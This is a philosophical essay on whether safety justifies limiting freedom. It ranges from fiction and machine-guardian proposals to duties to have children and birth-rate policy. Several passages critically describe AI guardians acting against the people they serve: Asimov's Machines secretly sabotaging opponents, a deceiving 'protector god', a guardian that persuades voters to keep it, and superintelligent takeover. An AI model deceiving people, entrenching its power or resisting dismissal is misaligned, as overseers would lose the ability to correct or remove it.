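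The cardinal offers to protect people from hunger, from one another and from their own consciences. Billions of them will live like happy children, singing after work and allowed to sin, while their rulers decide who may have children. The rulers, about a hundred thousand of them, will be miserable because only they know that there is nothing after death and that their Church abandoned Christ eight centuries ago. Refusing the offer is deadly. The cardinal has just burned about a hundred heretics and plans to burn Christ in the morning, though he finally lets him go and tells him never to return.

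The Grand Inquisitor claims that people gave up their freedom willingly. But they thought they were giving it to Christ's Church, and a person who signs a contract after the other side has lied about it has not really agreed. If the cardinal admitted that he expected no heaven and offered bread, order and forgiveness anyway, some people would accept, and their agreement would count for something. However, he thinks his rule rests on "Miracle, Mystery, and Authority" and could not survive such honesty, so a kinder inquisitor couldn't simply drop the lie and keep the rest.

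The evidence also contradicts his premise that free people cannot feed themselves, since Amartya Sen found that no functioning democracy with a free press has ever had a major famine. His further fear, that free people will use their inventions to destroy one another, is harder to dismiss, and Huemer's argument for surveillance starts from much the same fear.

### Stability in *Brave New World*

In Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), people accepted the government after the Nine Years' War, in which armies dropped anthrax bombs on cities and poisoned the water, and the economic collapse that followed. Airminded's *The Nine Years’ War* quotes the novel as saying that people then faced "a choice between World Control and destruction".

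In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, ten Controllers rule two billion people. Technicians grow embryos in bottles and add alcohol to the blood supply of lower-caste embryos to stunt them. Recorded voices teach sleeping children what to believe, and adults who feel unhappy take a drug called soma. Mustapha Mond, the Controller for Western Europe, calls stability "the primal and the ultimate need".

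Huxley's Mond is more candid than the Inquisitor, at least with the three dissatisfied men who visit his study. He admits that *Othello* is better than the "feelies", films that the audience can feel, and that he gave up a career in physics to govern. He thinks that great art needs unhappiness and that free science is too dangerous after the war. The Savage, a young man who grew up outside this society, replies that he claims "the right to be unhappy". The University of St Andrews' *Claiming the Right to Be Unhappy* (2022) quotes this exchange.

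Someone who values survival for the sake of science and art will think this world hardly worth preserving, while someone who only adds up happiness might call it a success. The lowest caste has also lost its autonomy, and ending censorship wouldn't restore it. Even if Mond reopened the laboratories and let everyone read Shakespeare, members of this caste couldn't follow a play, because technicians damaged them before birth so that they would enjoy simple work.

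Some people can refuse to a limited extent, because the Controllers send awkward individuals to islands, where they live with other independent minds. Helmholtz, a writer, picks the Falklands because he expects to write better in bad weather. Exile is far milder than being burned at the stake, but the Controllers decide who goes, and most people have been conditioned never to want to. Mond says that without the islands he would probably have to kill the dissenters.

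His evidence against self-government is an experiment in which the Controllers settled 22,000 members of the highest caste on Cyprus and left them to run their own affairs. Nobody wanted the dull jobs, and civil war broke out within six years. After 19,000 people had died, the survivors asked the Controllers to take over again. The experiment shows very little about free people in general, because the World State had caused the conflict itself by breeding and training every settler to expect interesting work.

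In a later foreword to *Brave New World*, Huxley said the story's most serious defect was that the Savage had only two alternatives, an insane life in utopia or a primitive life in an Indian village. Arguments that offer only extinction or a permanent guardian may have the same defect.

### Safety without limits

In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), Underhill sells household robots in a small town until black humanoid robots from a distant planet put him out of business. Their Prime Directive is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". Their inventor, Sledge, built them after weapons based on his discoveries had devastated his world, and he made sure that nobody could alter their instructions.

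The humanoids end war and crime. They also stop people from driving, using sharp tools or doing anything else that might hurt them. Underhill's daughter gives up the violin because the humanoids play so much better. Since unhappiness is a kind of harm, they give discontented people a drug or operate on their brains. People let the humanoids in willingly, after a free trial, but can't get rid of them. Sledge tries to destroy their central computer and fails. After the humanoids operate on him, he is cheerful and no longer believes that he invented them. Underhill pretends to be happy too, so that they will leave his brain alone.

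People mainly lose options here. Almost everything worth doing carries some risk, so a guardian ordered to prevent all harm will forbid almost everything. If the humanoids stopped people only from seriously endangering others, Underhill could climb mountains and saw wood again, and most of the horror would disappear. His daughter's problem would remain, though, because the humanoids would still be better musicians.

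In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom asks what people would do in a safe future where machines could do everything better. He sets aside how they could reach such a future. He distinguishes "shallow redundancy", in which nobody needs a job, from "deep redundancy", in which people also have no practical reason to do most other things. Under deep redundancy, for example, a pill keeps people as fit as exercise would, and a machine may look after their children better than they can.

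Bostrom thinks people could still feel pleasure, have rich experiences and do things for their own sake. They could also give themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do when they agree not to carry the ball to the hole by hand. Other purposes come from relationships and traditions. If a father wants to hear his daughter play, no machine can satisfy that wish for her.

That seems a good answer to the violinist, provided the machines let her practise. It works less well for politics. Citizens might debate a law for months, but if a guardian quietly corrected every serious mistake in it, their work would be closer to playing a game than to governing. Some people would still enjoy the debates, but they would have lost the responsibility that made the debates matter.

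### Asimov and humanity as a whole

Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. In *Robots and Empire* (1985), two robots decide that a Zeroth Law must come before it, which forbids a robot to harm humanity or, through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm. A robot that accepts the Zeroth Law may sacrifice individuals if it thinks humanity will benefit.

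Giskard, one of the two robots, can read and alter minds. He allows a villain's device to make the Earth slowly radioactive, without asking the people who live there, because he thinks they will then leave and settle the galaxy, to humanity's long-term benefit. He is not certain that he is right, and the conflict destroys his mind.

His uncertainty points to the practical difficulty of deciding what counts as harm to humanity. It is fairly easy to tell that a robot has broken someone's arm, but "harm to humanity" could mean extinction, stagnation or a smaller population than there might have been. In *Foundation and Earth* (1986), the other robot, Daneel, is still struggling with this thousands of years later, because humanity is an abstraction. A guardian that serves an abstraction can justify doing almost anything to a particular person, which is what Callahan feared about appeals to survival.

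Asimov's earlier story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) isolates the loss of self-rule better. Machines plan the world's economy, and everyone is at peace and well fed. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin discovers that the Machines have been arranging small failures at mines and factories so that people who oppose them lose their posts. The harm to each person is slight, and most people keep nearly all their options, such as writing plays or studying physics. Yet they can no longer decide whether the Machines should rule, because anyone who might persuade them to end that rule loses influence. The Machines also keep this secret, but disclosing it would hardly restore people's power to stop them.

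### Nozick's many utopias

The American philosopher Robert Nozick doubted that any one society could be best for everybody. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he listed many people, including Ludwig Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and the baseball player Yogi Berra, and asked what single way of life could suit them all. His own utopia is a framework in which people found communities, invite others to join and leave when they wish. A community may be much stricter than the framework, so a monastery can ban television and a commune can ban private property, as long as nobody forces people to join or stay.

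Such a framework could include one town for people who wanted to hand their consciences to an inquisitor and another for people who liked having humanoids do everything. Whether the residents were free would depend on whether they could really leave. A right to leave is of little use to people who have never heard of anywhere else, and even less to people deliberately raised not to want to leave. Nozick recognised that children would need to learn about other communities, which would require interfering with how some parents raise them.

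Leaving also doesn't protect anyone from a plague made in the next town. Suppose there are 1,000 communities, and each has a one-in-100,000 chance per year of releasing something that kills everyone. Any one of them would be very unlikely to do so within a century, but together they would leave humanity only about a 37% chance of surviving that long. Diversity helps protect humanity from a bad ideology, which might ruin one community and spare the rest, but it increases the risk of an accident that nobody can contain.

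Nozick's principles allow a response. He thinks a minimal state may stop people from attacking one another, and may forbid very risky activities if it compensates the people whom the ban disadvantages, such as someone with epilepsy who may not drive. The framework's authorities could therefore inspect laboratories and pay communities for giving up dangerous research. But inspectors would have to enter every community, including those founded to avoid inspection. If someone could make the weapon in a kitchen, inspectors would have to watch kitchens too. The communities could still differ in religion, work and family life, but none could refuse inspection. Since nobody could leave the framework, its members would need a vote on how the inspectors used their power.

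### Proposals for machine guardians

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) thinks humanity may need a machine guardian. He imagines a system about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to surveillance everywhere and control of a huge number of robots. Its goals would include ending disease and scarcity and preventing any technology that threatened its work. It would be strongly inclined not to do anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance.

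Goertzel wants his AI nanny to give up control within 200 years, but it would hand that control to a more intelligent AI. He suggests that if people still didn't know how to build one safely, they could restart the nanny for another couple of centuries. The abstract of the later journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, even allows for a nanny that holds off superhuman AI for ever.

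Goertzel calls his idea odious, but he thinks that governments are odious too and that the alternatives to his idea are worse. His case depends on the claim that a nanny would be much easier to build than a superintelligence that reliably remained friendly. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon object that making a nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the same problems. If they are right, anyone able to build a safe nanny would have much less need for one.

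Goertzel also answers the worry that absolute power corrupts by pointing out that this saying is about human psychology, so it need not apply to a machine. That is a fair point about greed, but a machine could also stay in power for ever because it misunderstood the conditions for leaving. Goertzel's whole answer is "Oops" when he considers what would happen if somebody noticed a fatal flaw after the nanny had taken over.

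The physicist Max Tegmark describes several other guardians among the twelve futures in his book *Life 3.0* (2017), which Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarises. The table compares four of them with Goertzel's nanny:

| Guardian | What it protects | What people lose | Can people refuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI nanny | Humanity, from dangerous technology, disease and scarcity | Privacy and control over technology | Not while it is in charge |
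| Benevolent dictator | Order and a good life for most people | Any say over the strictest rules | No, though most approve of it |
| Protector god | Human happiness and the feeling of being in control | The truth about who is in control | No, and many doubt that it exists |
| Gatekeeper | The world, from a second superintelligence | Further technological progress | No, but it interferes as little as it can |
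| Zookeeper | The existence of some humans | Nearly everything else | No |

The benevolent dictator in Tegmark's book runs a world quite like Nozick's framework. It divides the Earth into sectors for people who prefer learning, art, religion, wilderness or pleasure, and people may move between sectors. A few rules apply everywhere, and everyone wears a bracelet that can watch, sedate or kill the wearer. This solves the problem of the dangerous neighbour, but it does so by giving the framework a ruler that nobody can remove.

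The protector god deceives people as the Inquisitor does, but without his cruelty. Like the God Machine, it lets people think that events are their own doing. It must also allow some disasters it could prevent, since people would notice if nothing ever went wrong. A woman whose son died in one of these disasters might reasonably prefer to have been told the truth.

The zookeeper is the hardest case for anyone who thinks survival is always good, because humanity still exists but the captives lament their fate. Anyone with that view would have to accept that there is at least some reason to be glad humanity survived, though the captives' misery could be a stronger reason to wish the zoo had never existed.

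The philosopher of technology Mark Coeckelbergh (2021) imagines a guardian for the climate in *Green Leviathan or the Poetics of Political Liberty*, borrowing the sea monster that Hobbes used as a symbol of absolute government. Ritter (2022), in *Freedom in the Age of Climate Change*, retells Coeckelbergh's opening story, in which an environmental fighter leaves prison after twenty years and is delighted to find the world green. He then discovers that smart technology controls and manipulates everyone's behaviour, so the whole world has become a prison.

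In a later essay, *Freedom in the Anthropocene*, Coeckelbergh (2023) calls such a machine a "green Grand Inquisitor" because it would relieve people of the burden of choosing. It might use commands, which take away options, or "nudges", which steer people without forbidding anything. He thinks nudges also threaten freedom because they bypass people's reasoning.

Coeckelbergh defines freedom as what people are actually able to do, such as live a long time, live with others and take part in politics. This removes part of the conflict between freedom and safety. A tax on flights slightly reduces a traveller's freedom, but it may help a farmer on a Pacific island keep her home. A capable machine guardian could provide long lives and life with others better than most parliaments do, but not a real share in governing. Anyone who wants that share still has to decide how much safety to give up for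 it. Coeckelbergh wants democratic institutions to take on the guardian's role instead, and Ritter wonders whether strong institutions with a global reach are politically possible.

### Why a kind master is still a master

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit, who has done more than anyone else to revive the idea of freedom as non-domination, says that one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if the people affected have no control over it, even if it is neither cruel nor foolish. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) gives Pettit's example of a horse whose rider lets it go wherever it likes but can pull the reins at any time.

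A citizen has to obey laws, but need not be in the horse's position, because she can argue against a law, challenge it in court and help vote out those who passed it. Someone who depends on a kind master can only try to keep him in a good mood. Pettit suggests an "eyeball test": free people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery.

Robert Sparrow, who made a similar objection to the God Machine, applies this to superintelligence. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had said that if people were lucky, computers might keep them as pets. Many researchers therefore want to make sure that superintelligent machines will be friendly. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, thinks they have missed the larger problem, because "The pets of kind owners are still pets." His argument goes roughly like this:

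1. People are unfree if another agent can interfere in their lives and they can't control how it does so.
2. A government's power is compatible with freedom only if it must give reasons that citizens accept, and they can stop it when they are not convinced.
3. The final way to stop a government is to overthrow it.
4. A superintelligence would be able to defeat any attempt to overthrow it.
5. So people would be unfree under a superintelligence, however friendly it was.

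Sparrow argues that if a machine could turn against people whenever it wanted, they would still depend on its wishes, even if it were certain never to do so. For people to be free, the machine would have to be unable to act against them, presumably because its design prevented it from even wanting to. He doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence. He also warns that a machine with fixed motives might keep acting on a mistaken idea of people's interests.

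If anyone did manage it, the machine would be more like a wall than a master. Nobody has to flatter a wall. But a wall in the wrong place also stays where it is, and people who had built an unchangeable guardian badly could be free of any master and still unable to correct their mistake. (If its builders could change it and nobody else could, they would be the masters.)

Luck objects that Sparrow's argument proves too much. God would be even harder to overthrow than a superintelligence, so anyone who accepts the argument should hope that God doesn't exist. Some people have accepted this conclusion, such as the Russian anarchist Mikhail Bakunin, who wrote that if God existed, it would be necessary to abolish him. Most believers would presumably rather reject one of Sparrow's premises.

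Luck rejects the premise that people should want to be completely free. He imagines a future in which humans, corrupted by technology, decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. In one version, their friendly AI can't act against their interests, and they destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the other, the AI stops them. The second future is plainly better, although the machine dominates humanity. Luck concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much as they can have while still letting someone stop them when that is right.

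The example shows that human freedom isn't the only thing that matters, since the aliens have lives too, but it doesn't show that whoever protects them should answer to nobody, because a court representing both humans and aliens could also forbid the attack. Luck also compares the AI to parents, who have power over their children that the children can't control. But children grow up, and in most countries a court can take them away from parents who abuse them. Luck doesn't claim that adults are as immature as children, and he isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right sort of agent to dominate anyone.

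The comparison with parents came up again in August 2025, when the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts. He said the only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. But a baby influences its mother only because she cares, so it lacks the kind of control Pettit's standard requires, which would survive a change in her feelings.

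Sparrow and Luck may disagree less than it seems. Luck thinks a dominated future could be better overall, and Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, though he insists that this would be a threat rather than a promise. His argument gives people a strong reason not to build a superintelligent guardian when they have other ways to survive, but it doesn't imply that extinction would be better than living under one.

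### A guardian that people could dismiss

If people could vote the guardian out, all had an equal say, and it had to obey the result, it need not dominate them any more than an elected government does. A minority could still suffer if most voters were indifferent to it, so there would have to be courts as well. But if only a company or a committee of experts could turn the guardian off, everyone else would be at the mercy of that group, and all of Dahl's doubts about knowledge and virtue would apply to it.

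A guardian that voters could dismiss could still protect people. If the risk of extinction were 10% per century without a guardian and 1% with one, dismissing it for ten years in every century would raise the risk from 1% to about 1.9%. The power to dismiss it might even make people safer overall, because the guardian itself might have a dangerous flaw. If there were more than a 0.9% chance per century that such a flaw would destroy humanity, and voters could be relied on to notice it and dismiss the guardian in time, they would be safer with the power than without it.

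If a single year without protection would probably kill everyone, as in the earlier surveillance example, someone who values survival above all else would prefer a guardian nobody could remove, while someone who cares most about non-domination would accept the risk that voters might dismiss the guardian.

A guardian that people have the power to dismiss also differs from one that merely lets them dismiss it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell suggests building machines that are uncertain about what people want, so that they treat an attempt to switch them off as evidence that they are making a mistake. This would be a valuable safety measure. But if the machine could resist and doesn't, people still depend on its good will, as they would with a kind master. A guardian might also allow a fair vote on whether to keep it, but gently and truthfully persuade people that they can't manage without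 it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that governments and economies have served people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If machines take over these roles one by one, people could lose their influence without any machine seizing power. Citizens would still have the right to dismiss a machine guardian, but they could hardly do so safely if they no longer knew how to run a power station or a hospital. The AI company Anthropic wrote in its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models that giving AIs high-stakes power that might become irrevocable calls for extreme caution, and that it wants to avoid such decisions for now.

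One way to keep the right of dismissal real is to practise using it. A region could do without the guardian for a few weeks every year, while its own engineers, doctors and police took over. If the machine made excuses to stay in charge, or the hospitals couldn't cope, people would find out while they might still be able to fix it.

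## Extinction through free choices about having children

People could also end humanity without killing anyone or taking away anyone's liberty. In *Causing Death and Saving Lives* (1977), the British philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined a drug that makes people infertile but so happy that they don't mind having no children. If everyone took it, they would enjoy the rest of their lives and be the last generation. But Glover thought that ending the human race would be about the worst thing anyone could do.

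### What is wrong with taking the drug

Someone who values survival as an unconditional end would object that humanity is worth preserving and these people let it die out for the sake of a pleasant life. On this view, their happiness doesn't justify the loss, just as enjoying the fire wouldn't justify burning a Vermeer.

Someone who values humanity only while it is free has the same objection, because these people are free to the end. In the guarded world, that person sided with liberty. Here, their view gives people a reason not to use their liberty to remain childless, but not a reason to take that liberty from them.

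If survival matters because of the happy lives it makes possible, the drug prevents a vast number of them, which is a loss unless adding happy people is neither good nor bad. If survival matters because of achievements and unfinished projects, the drug may not be as pleasant as Glover supposes. It makes people content to be childless, but a woman who has spent thirty years on a dictionary may still mind that nobody will be left to use it. To make her content about that too, the drug would have to stop her caring about her work.

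If survival is only a means to freedom, it is harder to say what is wrong. Nobody has been forced, and a duty to make people free doesn't seem to include a duty to create more people who would be free. One can still object to the drug itself, because it permanently removes the option of having children. A generation that simply isn't having children has decades to change its mind. Glover's generation gives up that chance and then loses any wish to have it back, so its later contentment is poor evidence that it chose well.

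The choice would also have to be almost unanimous. If 10,000 people declined the drug and lived near enough to one another to marry, humanity could survive.

### From a reason to a duty

Suppose that people don't take a drug but just have too few children, generation after generation. One might then argue that somebody has to have more:

1. Humanity ought to continue.
2. It can continue only if people have children.
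3. So if too few people volunteer, someone has a duty to have children.

The second step is true unless machine successors count as humanity. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because the first step may mean only that humanity's survival would be good. More fine string quartets would also be good, but nobody has a duty to write one. To establish a duty, someone must show that people collectively owe it to somebody to have enough children. They would then need separate arguments to show that particular people bear a share of this duty and that the state may make them fulfill it.

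The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Parenthood and Procreation* notes that philosophers have mostly asked whether having children is ever wrong, rather than whether it could be obligatory. One exception is Gheaus (2015), who argues in *Could There Ever Be a Duty to Have Children?* for a collective responsibility to have enough children that nobody suffers great harm from depopulation. Her argument doesn't rely on the value of humanity.

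Her main example, which Plackovic (2022) quotes in *Why (Even) an Anti-Natalist Should Accept a Duty to Procreate*, is a country whose people have always drunk from wells that volunteers dig and maintain. Then nobody new wants the job. Unless people act together, everyone will die of thirst in twenty years, including some who are now children. It seems clear that they must arrange for somebody to dig. In the same way, today's children will one day be old and need younger people to grow their food and staff their hospitals.

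This is a good argument for a collective duty, and it assumes very little, since it appeals only to the needs of people who already exist. Even Finneron-Burns, who thinks extinction is wrong only because of what it does to existing people, could accept it. But because the duty rests only on those needs, it isn't a duty to keep humanity going. If machines could grow the food and nurse the old, the duty would lapse, as Plackovic concedes about a similar argument, and Glover's generation could take its drug.

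The South African philosopher David Benatar, who thinks it is wrong to have children, objects that having them to save existing people from harm is "a giant procreative Ponzi scheme" (quoted in Woolfe, 2025, *Do We Have a Moral Obligation to Continue the Human Race?*). Each generation escapes the harms of being the last by creating another that faces the same problem. But late investors in a Ponzi scheme lose their money, whereas most people who were born partly to look after their elders seem glad to be alive. Benatar's comparison works only if life is bad for nearly everyone. Sauchelli (2025), in *Axiological pessimism, procreation and collective responsibility*, starts from that kind of pessimism and derives the opposite collective duty, to stop having children, provided that stopping doesn't cause more of the same evil.

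Gheaus makes another argument in *The Right to Parent and Duties Concerning Future Generations*, starting from adults' interest in raising children. Today's children will grow up to have that interest, so we owe them a world in which they can be parents, and they will owe the same to their own children. These duties can continue indefinitely without anyone owing anything to people who may never exist. They end if people stop wanting children, because each generation owes the next only the opportunity to be parents. Gheaus (2019) also argues that we owe living children a sustainable population, and suggests that more than two adults could raise a child together, probably with fewer children in each family.

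### Whose duty it would be

Suppose 100 women need to have 210 children between them to replace their generation, and they freely choose to have 160. The group is 50 short, but no particular woman has failed to have a child she was responsible for having.

Plackovic suggests assigning the duty to have children to people who are able to have them, would be good parents and would sacrifice least, while everyone else compensates them. In Plackovic's example, two couples will starve in old age unless they have three children between them. One couple drinks heavily and would be violent, so the other couple should raise all three and the drinkers should help to pay. That seems fair among four people who know each other well. In a country of 50 million, an office would have to decide who would make a good mother and how much she would mind, and every woman who didn't want a child would have to argue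 for an exemption.

The Canadian philosopher Christine Overall denies that there is any such duty at present. Worried about overpopulation, she argues in *Why Have Children?* (2012) that adults in rich countries have a moral responsibility to have no more than one child each, and that those who have none do nothing wrong. She doesn't want the law to enforce this limit. She even opposes bonuses that stop after the second child, because they would make mothers and younger siblings suffer. She thinks nobody may compel people to meet their responsibility about family size, which is a consistent view, since we also have a duty to be kind that few people want the law to enforce.

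Gheaus considers three objections to enforcing a duty to have children: pregnancy takes over a woman's body and can damage her health, raising a child takes over much of a parent's life, and a child born to meet a quota may not be loved. According to Plackovic, Gheaus thinks these objections rule out force in present circumstances, when many people have children anyway, but wouldn't always be decisive. Artificial wombs would weaken the first objection, and sharing the work of child-rearing more widely would weaken the second. If people stopped having children altogether, she thinks the state could offer them incentives and "maybe even coerce" them.

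Plackovic is more willing to use force in a real emergency, and compares forced childbearing to conscription for a defensive war. If a young man can be forced to risk his life so that others aren't conquered, why can't a woman be forced to spend nine months pregnant so that others don't starve? I don't find this convincing. An invading army may arrive within weeks, but a shortage of births takes decades to hurt anyone, which leaves time to try money, nurseries and automation first. Immigration can help single countries but, as Plackovic points out, not the whole world. The comparison also leaves out the child, who may grow up with a parent who never wanted her.

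Valuing humanity for its own sake doesn't make force easier to justify, just as valuing a dying language doesn't justify forcing families to speak it at home. The objection to forcing a woman to bear a child comes from her claim to her own body, which doesn't get weaker because someone else wants to preserve something precious. Someone could believe that such claims give way when the species is at stake, but that is a further belief about rights and doesn't follow from thinking that humanity has final value. Hardin would have needed a similar belief to justify forcing people to have fewer children.

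### How fast populations shrink

Demographers study whether too few people are choosing to have children. They measure fertility by the number of children an average woman would have over her lifetime at current birth rates. In countries where few children die, a population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself without immigration.

The world fertility rate is 2.3 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990, according to IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century*, which reports the United Nations estimates of 2024. More than half of all countries are below 2.1, the replacement level. The Los Angeles Times' *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024) reports that nearly a fifth of countries, including China, Italy, South Korea and Spain, have "ultra-low" fertility, which the UN defines as below 1.4. Johnston (2025), in *Reframing Low Birth Rates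 as an Existential Opportunity*, gives rates of 1.6 for the United States and 0.7 for South Korea.

The United Nations (2024) expects the world's population to grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. In *World Population Prospects 2024*, it puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from its estimate of about 30% a decade earlier.

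Two economists, Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, expect world population to peak much sooner, in 2056, and think world fertility has already fallen below replacement (Aris, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, 2026). A Chinese account of their paper, 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), gives their peak as 9 billion and adds that fertility is still trending downward in 219 countries and territories, with no clear sign of levelling off in any of them. Even so, there would be more people in 2056 than there are today.

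After the peak, the speed of population decline depends on how far fertility stays below replacement. If women have 1.4 children on average and replacement requires 2.1, each generation is two-thirds the size of the one before. A population of 9 billion would fall to 6 billion after one generation, 4 billion after two and 2.7 billion after three. The table assumes that a generation lasts 30 years and that the proportions of old and young people are already stable. In reality, a population with many young adults keeps growing for a while after fertility drops.

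| Constant fertility | Size of each generation compared with the last | Population after 90 years | Population after 300 years | Time until fewer than 10,000 remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | Six-sevenths | 5.7 billion | 1.9 billion | About 2,700 years |
| 1.4 | Two-thirds | 2.7 billion | 156 million | About 1,000 years |
| 0.7 | One-third | 333 million | 152,000 | About 370 years |

The alarming last row applies South Korea's fertility rate to the whole world. It shows only what would happen if fertility stayed the same for centuries, which it never has. World fertility fell by one child per woman in little more than thirty years. The UN publishes several scenarios because it doesn't know what people will choose. *Global population growth is slowing* (Buchholz, 2026) notes that if fertility is lower than the UN's middle scenario assumes, the population would begin to fall in the early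 2060s, two decades earlier than in that scenario.

Applying a single rate to everyone also ignores groups that have large families. Suppose that 1% of the 9 billion belong to communities that grow by half each generation, while everyone else shrinks by a third. The total would fall for about 180 years, to roughly 1.8 billion, and then rise again, because by then most people would belong to the growing communities. The psychologist Michael Ashton, whom Overall quotes, makes a similar point about campaigns for smaller families. People who respond to them have fewer children, so if children take after their parents, later generations will contain fewer people who respond.

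Children often don't take after their parents. If a third of those born into the growing communities left and had small families, the communities would stop growing but not shrink. The communities could still keep humanity in existence if they were large enough to look after themselves.

### The case for stabilising the population

In *After the Spike* (2025), the economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso argue that people should want to avoid a long decline in world population. The title refers to a graph in which population rises sharply over a few centuries and, if fertility stays below replacement, falls about as steeply. They don't claim that this decline is certain or that humanity will die out, but they say that nothing will stop it automatically. They count 26 countries where lifetime fertility has dropped below 1.9 children per woman since 1950, and it hasn't returned to replacement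 in any of them.

Spears and Geruso think each of us benefits from other people's existence. A vaccine costs as much to invent for one million people as for one billion, and more people make more discoveries that everybody can use. They also think it is better, other things being equal, if more good lives are lived. They argue that a smaller population will come too late to save the climate, because the world has to cut its emissions over the next few decades, when the population will still be large. They want the population to level off rather than grow for ever, and they oppose forcing anyone to have children.

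Their argument about the climate is strong against people who would rely on falling births instead of cutting emissions. It is weaker against Overall, who wants both and points out that a child in a rich country uses resources for eighty years or more. Johnston also objects to talk of a "crisis" and sees low birth rates partly as an opportunity. Anyone who is neutral about creating happy lives will reject the appeal to future people, though not the appeal to vaccines. If the aim is more discoveries, educating the many clever children who now leave school early might achieve that sooner than extra births would.

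The book gives only indirect support to someone who cares about the survival of humanity itself. A stable population of one billion would preserve the species as well as one of ten billion, unless having fewer people made it harder to survive a plague or stop an asteroid. Population size matters much more to someone who values survival for the lives and discoveries it makes possible.

### Romania's Decree 770

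Nicolae Ceaușescu's communist government in Romania tried to raise the birth rate by force. In October 1966 it issued Decree 770, which banned abortion for most women. Abortion had been legal since 1957 and had become the usual way to limit family size because contraceptives were scarce. In 1965 there were about four abortions for every birth. The decree exempted women over 45, women with at least four children, victims of rape or incest, and women whose pregnancies threatened their lives or involved a serious hereditary illness. The state also made contraceptives almost impossible to buy and taxed childless adults over 25. In the 1980s it sent doctors into factories to examine women for pregnancy.

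At first the decree worked. Births nearly doubled, from about 274,000 in 1966 to 528,000 in 1967, and fertility rose from 1.9 to 3.7 children per woman. Then people found ways around the law, through illegal abortions, smuggled contraceptives and bribes. By 1973 fertility was down to about 2.4, and by 1983 the birth rate was back to its 1966 level. The government tightened the rules in the following years, but the birth rate rose only slightly.

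Many women died because of the ban. Maternal deaths rose from about 85 per 100,000 births in 1966 to about 170 in 1989, the highest rate in Europe, and unsafe abortions caused more than four-fifths of these deaths. Around 10,000 women died from such abortions while the decree was in force. Many parents also gave up children they couldn't support, and about 100,000 children were living in state institutions by 1989. The new government repealed the ban within days of overthrowing Ceaușescu that December, and the maternal death rate halved in a year.

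The economist Cristian Pop-Eleches found that children born just after the abortion ban did slightly better at school and work than those born just before it. This was because educated women in cities had been the most likely to have abortions, so more of the children born after the ban had educated mothers. When he compared children from similar families, those born after the ban did worse.

Ceaușescu wanted a larger nation with more workers. He wasn't trying to save humanity, whose numbers were growing faster in the late 1960s than ever before or since. So we can't learn from Romania whether force would be justified if the species were dying out, but we can learn something about whether force works. The state took control of millions of women's bodies and got a large rise in births that lasted about three years. That result should discourage someone who cares only about survival.

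A government with better surveillance might have sustained the birth rate for longer. But it would have had to keep coercing every later generation, since people forced to have children don't pass on a desire to have them.

### Helping people to have the children they want

In 1994, governments meeting in Cairo affirmed that people have a basic right "to decide freely and responsibly the number and spacing of their children", a wording the UN Population Division still uses. This right counts equally against Decree 770 and China's one-child policy. It also includes having the means to decide, so it is more than a right to be left alone.

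In 2025 the United Nations Population Fund published a survey of about 14,000 people in 14 countries. Nearly one in five adults of reproductive age expected to have fewer children than they wanted, and the most common obstacle was money. Cheaper housing or a nursery place would make these people freer by giving them an option they now lack. Someone who values humanity's survival only as a means to freedom therefore has a reason to encourage births in this way, even if she sees nothing good in creating free people. She also has a reason to do so for the sake of today's young people, who will have few choices in old age if there is nobody to drive buses or perform operations.

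Help of this kind isn't neutral between parents and childless people, who also pay for the nurseries. Gheaus thinks that if having enough children is a collective responsibility, this bears on whether childless people should pay. *Egalitarian Justice, Population Size and Parents' Responsibility* points out that any way of sharing the costs of children also affects how many children people choose to have, so a government can't avoid influencing the size of the population. A subsidy is still very different from a ban, because a woman who doesn't want children can pay her taxes and remain childless.

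Encouraging people to have children may not be enough. South Korea has spent more than $200 billion on raising its birth rate since 2006, but fertility fell to 0.72 children per woman in 2023, though it has risen a little since. The government may have spent the money on the wrong things, or many people may want a career, sleep and a small flat more than a second child.
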